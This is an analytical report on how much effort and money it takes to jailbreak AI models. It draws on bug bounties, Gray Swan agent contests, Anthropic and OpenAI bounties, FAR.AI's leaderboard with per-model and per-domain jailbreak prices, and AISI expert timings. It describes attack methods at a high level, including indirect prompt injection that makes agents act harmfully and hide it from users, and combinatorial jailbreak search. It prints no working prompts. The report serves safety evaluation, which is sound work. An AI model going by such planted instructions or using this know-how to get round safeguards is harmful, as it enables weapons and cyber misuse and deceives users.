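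The closest evidence comes from bug bounties for ordinary software. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 3,800 records from August 2014 to January 2020 from HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations. They estimated a price elasticity of supply of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, and concluded that reasons other than money largely motivate the people who report bugs. Most did the work part-time, and 27% were full-time students. This supports the idea that the size of a bounty hardly affects how many bugs people report, but the data did not distinguish serious bugs from trivial ones.

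Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) could make that distinction in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, which studied Google's main bounty programme before and after the company raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. The elasticity was 0.206 for all bugs together, close to the HackerOne figure, but 7.24 for bugs in Google's most sensitive systems. The average payment for bugs in those systems rose by 124%, from about $7,400 to $16,600, and the number found rose tenfold, from one every three months to more than three a month.

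That estimate is uncertain because the bugs are rare. There were about six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4, but even its lower bound is ten times the elasticity for bugs in general. Two other Google programmes that had not changed their posted rewards had no significant increase in bugs.

Higher pay hardly changed the number of newcomers, but a few of them were very productive, and people already in the programme found more of the valuable bugs.

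Jailbreaking is probably similar, but with even more casual participants because it requires only ordinary language. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 people in which some participants with no technical training succeeded. Money is unlikely to change how many people casually try to make a chatbot swear. It probably matters more for universal jailbreaks of well-defended models, which take skill and days of work. Some of the 405 people Anthropic invited to attack its classifiers for prize money were full-time bounty hunters.

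Stronger safeguards take longer to break. People who only want a piece of information will often respond by giving up or looking elsewhere. Those who treat jailbreaking as a video game may find the harder challenge more attractive, at least for a while, though few of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed seem likely to have spent 27 hours on one attack. So the claim that the time required barely affects how many jailbreaks people produce is probably right for easy jailbreaks but wrong for the difficult ones, which are the most dangerous.

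### How many people mean harm

The number of attempts greatly overstates the danger. If 9% of UK adults, about five million people, have tried to get past a refusal, very few of them can be planning an attack. Many were reacting to a refusal they thought was mistaken, so a company that reduced its false refusals would probably see fewer attempts. Grosse and Ebert suggest a less restricted "experimental mode" for some uses.

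None of these studies could measure how few jailbreakers mean harm. Even if all 231 jailbreakers in the survey had answered honestly and none had meant harm, the true share could still be as high as about 1.3% (by the standard rule of thumb, 3 ÷ 231), or 65,000 people across the UK. Criminals do use jailbreaks, and they are unlikely to say so in a questionnaire.

The harmless majority also makes malicious users harder to find. Grosse and Ebert point out that a company may struggle to tell playful behaviour from a real attack, so it has to sort through many jokes and experiments to find the few requests that matter. And once a hobbyist's jailbreak is public, other people can use it to do harm, even if the hobbyist meant none.

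## What competitions and bounties show about effort

Contests can show how long a jailbreak took to find and how many people tried and failed, which forum posts rarely do. The organisers choose the model, write the questions, decide what counts as a success and log every attempt, so researchers can calculate the average effort per successful jailbreak.

One of the earliest competitions was HackAPrompt, an open online contest that ran in 2023. Entrants picked a challenge and a model, typed a prompt and immediately saw the reply. According to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), the prizes totalled $37,500, but the cash prizes it lists add up to $16,500. Most of the rest seems to have been credits for sponsors' products. The organisers kept both the prompts entrants tried while experimenting and the more polished ones they submitted. The experimental prompts are better for measuring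 effort because they include more of the failures.

DEF CON held its first public contest for attacking chatbots the same year. The models in both contests are long obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current safeguards, but later organisers kept much of the format.

### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

Gray Swan, a security company, runs some of the largest contests, with support from AI companies and the AI Security Institute. Many of the attacks in these contests target AI agents, which are models that can use tools to send emails, run code or buy things. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them follows them and acts against its user. These attacks differ from the usual jailbreak because the attacker wants to control the agent, not to get information the model should withhold.

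*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that covered both kinds of attack. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every task. The prizes totaled $171,800, or about $2.80 per success.

| What the attacker wanted | Success when asking the agent directly | Success when planting text |
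|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A goal that conflicts with the agent's rules | 7.0% | no figure |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text worked almost five times as often as asking directly, measured by the share of user sessions that succeeded. Overall, only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded.

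The direct attacks also varied in kind. In one task, the attacker had to persuade a drug company's sales agent to charge $350 for a vial of insulin when the legal limit was $35. That breaks the agent's rules but gives nobody dangerous knowledge. Direct requests for prohibited content, such as malicious code or a scam, are the nearest match to a jailbreak, and they succeeded in 4.8% of sessions.

Gray Swan then held a contest limited to attacks that use planted text, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The prize fund was $40,000, or about $4.60 per success. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent both do something harmful and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus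 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These prices are low partly because the rules favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters, so the contest measured only how hard it was to get past a model's training.

Gray Swan has since made this a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a new three-week bounty that offers larger prizes and tests agents in software that companies sell. Repeated rounds could eventually show whether successful attacks are taking more work, but only if the tasks stay about equally hard.

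### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic has published the most detailed results on universal jailbreaks, beginning with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). About 800 people applied to join a bounty on HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. The researchers counted 183 participants as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

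The participants had two months to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak worked on. It told participants which answers had passed and then allowed them one retry.

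No participant got the model to answer all ten questions. To estimate the effort, the researchers used logs to count the short periods in which each person was active, then adjusted the total using a survey of participants. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites the cautious end of this range, "over 3,000 hours." The researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the whole range too high.

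The result also depends on how many of the ten questions a jailbreak must answer to qualify as universal. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six in enough detail to count. If a majority is enough, the participants found at least nine universal jailbreaks, or about one every 520 hours.

Many of these reports were probably less useful than their scores suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some people asked a harmless-looking version of the question, and others got answers so long that they covered enough of the expected points. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five questions. The most successful person answered six across all their reports.

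One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding the report makes sense in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker would not have cared which part of the system failed.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attempts against models with different safeguards. With both classifiers, 0.5% of the attempts produced a harmful answer, compared with 14% when refusal training was the only protection. Even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this last rate was so low because people had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Attackers who heavily disguise a question may therefore get an answer to a different one.

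To connect these scores with real harm, the researchers treated a weapons project as a series of steps. Suppose an attacker, like the best participant, has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, because it assumes the steps are independent, and a real attacker could try again or fill a gap from a textbook.

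The bounty showed that people found it very hard to get past an extremely strict filter. The version of the classifiers they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which would have made it useless as a product.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of its safeguards for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours each. There was no cash prize at first, but on the third day the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

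Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. A team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, won $20,000 with a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline because it needed changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the other two teams used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic decided to pay all four a total of $55,000.

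The late successes could reflect practice, the prize money or both. The challenge had no comparison group, so the effects cannot be separated.

### Hours and dollars per jailbreak

The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak for about 3,700 hours of work. The $55,000 in prize money comes to about $15 per hour, which is very little for skilled security work. The first bounty paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour using the best estimate of hours worked. People accepted these rates without knowing whether they would earn anything, which fits the evidence that many jailbreakers work for fun or recognition.

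But the 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, including more than 330 who never finished. The two winners worked far less. The challenge lasted seven days, so even without sleep they could have worked at most 168 hours each, or 336 together, which is 9% of the total. Their prize was worth at least $60 per hour, while most participants earned nothing.

A company that wants to know how long its safeguard will survive in public should look at the crowd's total hours, because everyone will be trying at once. An attacker who hires people without knowing who is talented also has to pay those who fail. Someone who already has the right skills would need closer to the number of hours the winners spent.

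Successful attackers in Anthropic's later tests reported their own hours. They averaged 27 hours against the older classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the only universal jailbreak against the next version took 100 hours. These figures have the opposite bias from the crowd's total, because they leave out everyone who failed and probably also the successful attackers' own failures on earlier projects.

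One success is also a very small sample. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a steady rate, finding one in 3,700 hours is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 660 to more than 140,000 hours per jailbreak (a 95% confidence interval). The estimate would fall to 1,850 hours if the borderline case were counted too, and to 925 if all four teams that passed were counted.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of the classifiers, with maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They called a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

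| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Anthropic tested the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, no one got it to answer all eight questions, so Anthropic said that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak. After 30 hours, however, one person found a high-risk vulnerability that would count as universal under the majority definition.

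The 1,736 hours are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the production system were no stronger than the one in the public challenge, and the true rate for the public one were exactly one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would still be about 63%.

Counting the high-risk vulnerabilities gives a better comparison. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts should have turned up 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%. So the production system is probably stronger, but this test alone does not establish it. The improvement is somewhat more convincing because, for the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading guides, which should have made their work easier. But it also replaced four of the eight questions, so the tests were not identical.

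### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series of bounties but published much less about them. The first, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), opened in July and was for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent that could pass a ten-level biology and chemistry challenge. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) opened in August and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts.

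OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened to applications in April, kept the $25,000 reward but reduced the number of questions to five. The jailbreak had to work in a new chat without setting off the company's moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27.

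None of these announcements gives any results. Participants in the GPT-5.5 bounty had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders do not know how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won.

The larger reward is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have doubled it because nobody had succeeded, because too few skilled people had applied, or because it considered the risk more serious. A reward shows what a company will pay for a jailbreak, but readers can estimate the effort needed to find one only if the company also publishes the number of participants and the hours they spent.

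In November 2026, Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI would pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional, critical security flaw of the conventional kind, more than three times the reward for a universal jailbreak in biology. The comparison is rough because the larger figure is a maximum that includes bonuses.

A prize paid only for the first success is worth less to each entrant than it appears. If 50 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, each wins at most $500 on average, or about $17 per hour for 30 hours of work.

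### A large crowd or a few experts

In the public challenge, only six of the 339 participants passed the seventh level, and four passed the eighth. This could mean that a few experts do all the important work, or it could be due to luck. Even if everyone were equally skilled, only a handful of participants would win if jailbreaks were very rare.

The Gray Swan data are more informative. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One person contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios on nine models. Three other people each supplied one of the next three groups, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The researchers conclude that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

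But one person can reuse a good idea many times, so the 63 attacks may represent a single discovery. The contest also tested attacks that use planted text, and the people best at these may not be the best at getting a model to give forbidden help.

The same study provides some evidence about crowd size. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Models that attracted more people did not have clearly higher success rates, but most attracted between 130 and 160 people, so the range was too narrow to reveal much.

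Anthropic's two-stage system provides stronger evidence that experts have an advantage. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a single jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants were numerous and could earn up to $35,000, but they apparently lacked some skill, time or software that these experts had.

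Crowd size can still matter when an organiser doesn't already know someone who can find a universal jailbreak, because a larger crowd is more likely to include such a person. If a fraction *p* of people have the ability, the chance that a random group of *n* people includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one person in 339 had it, the chance would be about 8% for a group of 30, 63% for a group of 339, and 95% for a group of 1,000.

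A large crowd is most likely useful mainly for finding a few experts. This benefits a company running a bounty, because it can invite the winners back. It also means that many failed attempts provide only limited reassurance, since the right person may not have tried.

The attacks that beat the best-defended models are also the most useful against other models. When Dziemian and colleagues retested successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the retested attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An expert who beats the best-defended model may therefore be able to break several others with little extra work.

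### How contests differ from real attacks

Several rules make contests easier than real attacks. In Anthropic's public challenge, an automated grader told people whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate accounts that kept setting off the classifiers and patch any weakness it found. A contest in which people can fail hundreds of times without losing their accounts does not measure how much bans hinder attackers.

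The fixed questions can bias the results in either direction. Participants can adjust a jailbreak until it works on the eight questions, even if it would fail on a ninth. But one unusually difficult question can disqualify a jailbreak that would be very useful in practice. In Anthropic's first bounty, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need to answer.

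The grader also made mistakes. In the public challenge, it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% for the fourth question. These errors probably did not change the result, because Anthropic estimated that only 0.26% of all gradings would have changed on a second run, and Anthropic checked the work of the two people who had stopped one level short.

The choice of participants probably makes safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic selected people for its first bounty partly for their ethics, and OpenAI vets its applicants. People who want to keep a jailbreak for themselves have little reason to enter. Sharma and colleagues also point out that participants earned payment once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to look for anything better.

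The prizes may also be far below what a jailbreak is worth to a criminal or a government. When Google roughly tripled its top reward for software bugs, the number of the most valuable reports rose sharply, so a richer buyer could probably get more than these contests did. At $100 per hour, professional testers would charge $370,000 for the 3,700 hours that went into the public challenge. A government could easily afford that, but it would struggle to hire hundreds of people to work on a chemical weapons jailbreak without anyone reporting it.

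## Tests that put a price on breaking a model

Contest results depend on who enters and how hard they try, which makes models difficult to compare. FAR.AI tried to solve this by running the same attacks on every model and adding up the cost. Its AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, ranks models by how much they cost to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead records how many hours its own experts need to jailbreak a model.

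### One set of attacks for every model

Timm and colleagues, who built the leaderboard, began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so they tested a sample of 1,500. The software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

The researchers tried these candidates on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions chosen to have little or no innocent use, and outside experts reviewed them. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all the requests. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the weakest, answering 15 of the 180 technical questions at least once in ten tries.

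Running every candidate on every request would have taken about 2.2 million queries for four models. To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They then tried the remaining candidates on 24 new requests per domain under the same rule. They ran those that passed again on all 72 and counted them as universal jailbreaks if they worked on more than 75%. The first screen loses few good candidates, since a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing it.

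The grading is a bigger source of error. An AI model graded the answers, and FAR.AI staff checked 600 of its decisions by hand. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published one.

The grader did worst in biology, where it missed 33% of the successes. If it had missed that share for every candidate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would have scored about 67% and failed the test. The errors cannot have been spread that evenly, because ten jailbreaks passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. The 33% also comes from only 60 answers. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than the results for other domains.

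### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,200 |

Each of the first two prices is the amount the researchers spent on the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. These prices imply that the whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, so a small organisation or a determined individual could afford to repeat it.

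*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower price for Grok, $24, if the attacker only wants help with cyberattacks. It also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical paper contradicts this. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one domain.

A newer model was not always harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 had none of the biology jailbreaks that the expert's candidates revealed in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal jailbreaks in this test, and neither did their successors.

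### How the detailed price works

A simple average counts 63 slight variations on one idea the same as 63 different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated a second, more detailed price for an attacker who stops after finding one universal jailbreak in a chosen domain. It is the product of four numbers:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × duplication factor

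The third number comes from how common working jailbreaks are. For Grok, 63 of 1,000 candidates succeeded, or about one in 16. For Gemini, 18 of 1,000 did, or about one in 56. These counts include any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, so the rate within a single domain is usually lower.

Suppose one in 16 candidates works in the domain an attacker cares about. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A candidate that survives gets 103 queries in total, the number Timm and colleagues calculated an attacker would need to be confident it is reliable. If one candidate in five survives the screen, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 queries per candidate. Sixteen candidates take 432 queries, which cost about $43 at an invented price of 10 cents per query.

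An attacker who skipped the screen would run 103 queries on every candidate, at a total cost of about $165. In FAR.AI's own estimates, the price of a jailbreak was also higher without screening, by roughly 5 to 11 times.

The duplication factor raises the price when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. The researchers measure the overlap between two jailbreaks by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number of distinct blocks in the pair, ignoring any block that every candidate contains. If two jailbreaks use six distinct blocks in total and share three of them, the overlap is 0.5.

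If every pair among ten equally good jailbreaks has an overlap of 0.5, the formula counts them as only 10² ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 distinct jailbreaks. The duplication factor is then 10 ÷ 1.8, or about 5.5, which would raise the $43 in the example to roughly $240. If the ten had no overlap, the factor would be 1 and the price would stay at $43.

This adjustment is debatable because someone drawing candidates at random from FAR.AI's collection would have a one-in-16 chance of success each time, whether or not the successful ones were alike. Duplication probably matters more after the company responds, since one patch might stop ten jailbreaks that depend on the same idea, while unrelated ones could each need their own.

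The next table gives the detailed prices for the two weaker models. It also lists the share of technical questions, sent without a jailbreak, that each company's systems blocked before the model began to answer.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: price | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: price | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 38.9% | $307 | 2.8% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 80.6% | over $14,200 | 97.2% |
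| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 2.8% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Biology was the only domain in which both companies blocked most requests, and the only one without a universal jailbreak. This suggests that their biology classifiers helped, although the grader's errors may explain part of the result. Blocking plain requests is not enough, because Grok blocked 39% of the chemical questions and its lowest jailbreak price was still in chemistry. It isn't always necessary either, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 2.8% of the chemical questions at this stage, yet no candidate jailbreak was universal against it. A later layer must have stopped the candidates.

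Claude Fable 5 blocked every question in every domain. The leaderboard does not penalise a company for false refusals, so a model that refused everything would share first place.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

The two methods sometimes give conflicting results. By the simple average, cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain, at $24. By the detailed method, they are the most expensive of the four domains with a successful jailbreak, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close variants of each other.

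The detailed price also depends heavily on whether the attacker screens candidates first. With three test queries per candidate, the median price across the five domains was $122 for Grok and $285 for Gemini. Without screening, it was $925 for Grok and $3,300 for Gemini.

As Timm and colleagues raised the success rate required for a universal jailbreak, the estimated price fell, even though a stricter requirement should make jailbreaks rarer and more expensive to find. In this method, a stricter requirement also reduces the number of queries needed to confirm each jailbreak, and that saving was larger than the added expense of finding one.

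The price per query comes from each company's price list, so a company that doubled its fees would double the cost of jailbreaking its model without improving its safeguards.

None of these choices changed the order of the models. Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak, Gemini came next, and the other two were far more expensive. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the prices, which also leave out wages and the cost of building FAR.AI's software.

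### How zero successes can produce a price

The researchers found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could not calculate an average cost and instead estimated a minimum. If one in every 333 candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working ones only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 failures, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 333 candidates worked, in which case an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. FAR.AI multiplied that minimum by the cost of testing each candidate to get a lower bound of about $14,200.

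This bound partly measures how much testing FAR.AI did. Twice as many failed attempts would have roughly doubled it, even with the same safeguards. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which it found nothing, so the figure can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better defended in biology than Grok. The bound is also on the average, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

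The bound applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI tested, in which each candidate attack was fixed in advance. The researchers excluded attacks that change in response to the model's answers. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the organisation chose not to use the hardest possible test.

GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that experts at AISI developed one in six hours that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied. At $100 per hour, six hours of expert work would cost $600. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, and AISI could not verify how well the changes worked, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version than AISI did.

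GPT-5.6 also had weaknesses that the leaderboard did not show. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's own report on the model states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks it received, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that GPT-5.6 Sol has since helped with cyberattacks in response to a universal jailbreak.

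0DIN's results for Claude Opus 4.8 are similar. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for that model, but 91 of the known jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on it. The two organisations may define success differently, since a jailbreak can work on some requests without coming close to FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

### What an expert adds

FAR.AI's red-teamer was far better than chance at choosing combinations. Of the 500 candidates the red-teamer chose by hand, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 (1.8%) for Gemini. The red-teamer's success rate per candidate was about 12 times higher for Grok and 26 times higher for Gemini.

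At a 77% success rate, an attacker would need to try only 1.3 candidates on average. The attacker would use most of the queries to confirm that the jailbreak was reliable.

The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. They could probably have done even better, because the expert had to spread the candidates evenly across 23 main approaches and did not adapt them to any particular model. But these results reflect one person's skill, and another expert might have chosen much better or worse.

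The expert and the random search mostly did well on the same combinations of domain and model. Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively but did not find new kinds of weakness. The expert's candidates produced no universal jailbreaks against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

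FAR.AI estimates that a person could find some of the public building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a Google search. The expert added the knowledge of which ones to combine. Forums can make attacks easier even after every prompt posted there has stopped working, because people can reuse the ideas behind the prompts.

The researchers assumed that companies had patched well-known prompts. They did not test this, but it fits the very low success rate of the shared prompts that Gasmi and colleagues tried on commercial models. But some companies patch more slowly. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

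Software can replace some of the expert's trial and error. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that got past two leading companies' classifiers, with queries costing about $330 for one and $210 for the other. Experts had spent months developing the attack, and it ran on accounts exempt from bans.

Wages can easily exceed the query fees. At $100 per hour, 35 minutes of a red-teamer's time costs as much as FAR.AI's average jailbreak for Grok. But someone who has built the software can reuse it on the next model, so later attacks cost less than the first.

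### Expert hours at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier, based on tests with requests for help with biological misuse. The earlier model took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would have taken far longer but did not measure this. It reports that its universal jailbreaks reliably get answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

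The 10 minutes exclude the time someone else had spent discovering the public weakness, so the comparison is partly between copying a jailbreak and inventing one. If the second company had only patched that weakness, AISI's experts would still have had to look for another, and the time would probably have risen. AISI credits the improvement to new layers of safeguards and faster patching, which is plausible, but two tests cannot show how much each contributed.

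*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives more of AISI's jailbreak times. On one model, a universal jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes for one recent model to five hours for another.

If those times are typical, safeguards against cyber misuse have improved. In 2025, requests outside biology tended to be much easier to unlock than biology requests, but in 2026 a cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models.

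Davies, who works on AISI's red team, called expert time "a pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that the experts' methods become more sophisticated whenever the safeguards do, so an hour of their work in late 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2023. If so, the 40-fold increase would understate how much the safeguards had improved against attackers who had not kept up.

These hours cannot be compared directly with those from contests. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours in total to produce one universal jailbreak, roughly 500 times as long as AISI's seven-hour test. But that total includes the time of hundreds of people who failed, many of them beginners, while AISI timed specialists who had spent two years on this work and brought their existing tools. The two tests also used different questions and standards of success. Unlike a criminal, AISI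 cooperates with the companies and does not have to avoid detection.

### Smarter models are not automatically safer

AISI found that more capable models were only slightly better at resisting jailbreaks. Some researchers had expected a clearer advantage because more capable models would understand what the attacker was trying to do. AISI used data from the Gray Swan contest, in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies noted that the relationship was much too weak to explain a 40-fold increase in effort.

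This is evidence about AI agents under many kinds of attack, and GPQA measures only one aspect of capability. Still, other rankings are consistent with it. F5, a company that sells security products, reported in June that models of similar capability were at opposite ends of its security ranking (F5, 2026). Its August ranking, in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (F5, 2026), put Claude Fable 5 first for both security and capability and Grok 4.5 at the bottom for security, which also matches FAR.AI's results.

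Greater capability can even help an attacker, since a powerful model may correctly interpret a disguised request that a simpler classifier misses. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. Timm and colleagues explain the leaderboard in a similar way, since Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year improving their layered safeguards. FAR.AI says every weakness it found in the other two models is of a type that has a known defence.

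If that is right, SpaceXAI and Google could raise the price of a jailbreak considerably by copying their competitors. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard based on this idea, which is that a company should be able to stop every easily found attack of the types on the leaderboard. An expert who adapts to the model's answers could still break a model that meets this standard.

### Other units and newer models

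Ehghaghi and colleagues add up all the arithmetic operations an attack uses and call the total "computational pressure". Unlike a dollar price, this total doesn't change when a company changes its fees.

The operations may cost very little. A hypothetical attack that takes 50 trillion operations per request would need less than a second on a modern AI chip, which can perform hundreds of trillions per second. For a well-defended model on a company's own servers, expert time and the risk of a ban are likely to matter far more. Outsiders also cannot count the operations precisely, because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. Counting operations is therefore most useful for open-weight models, which an attacker can run privately.

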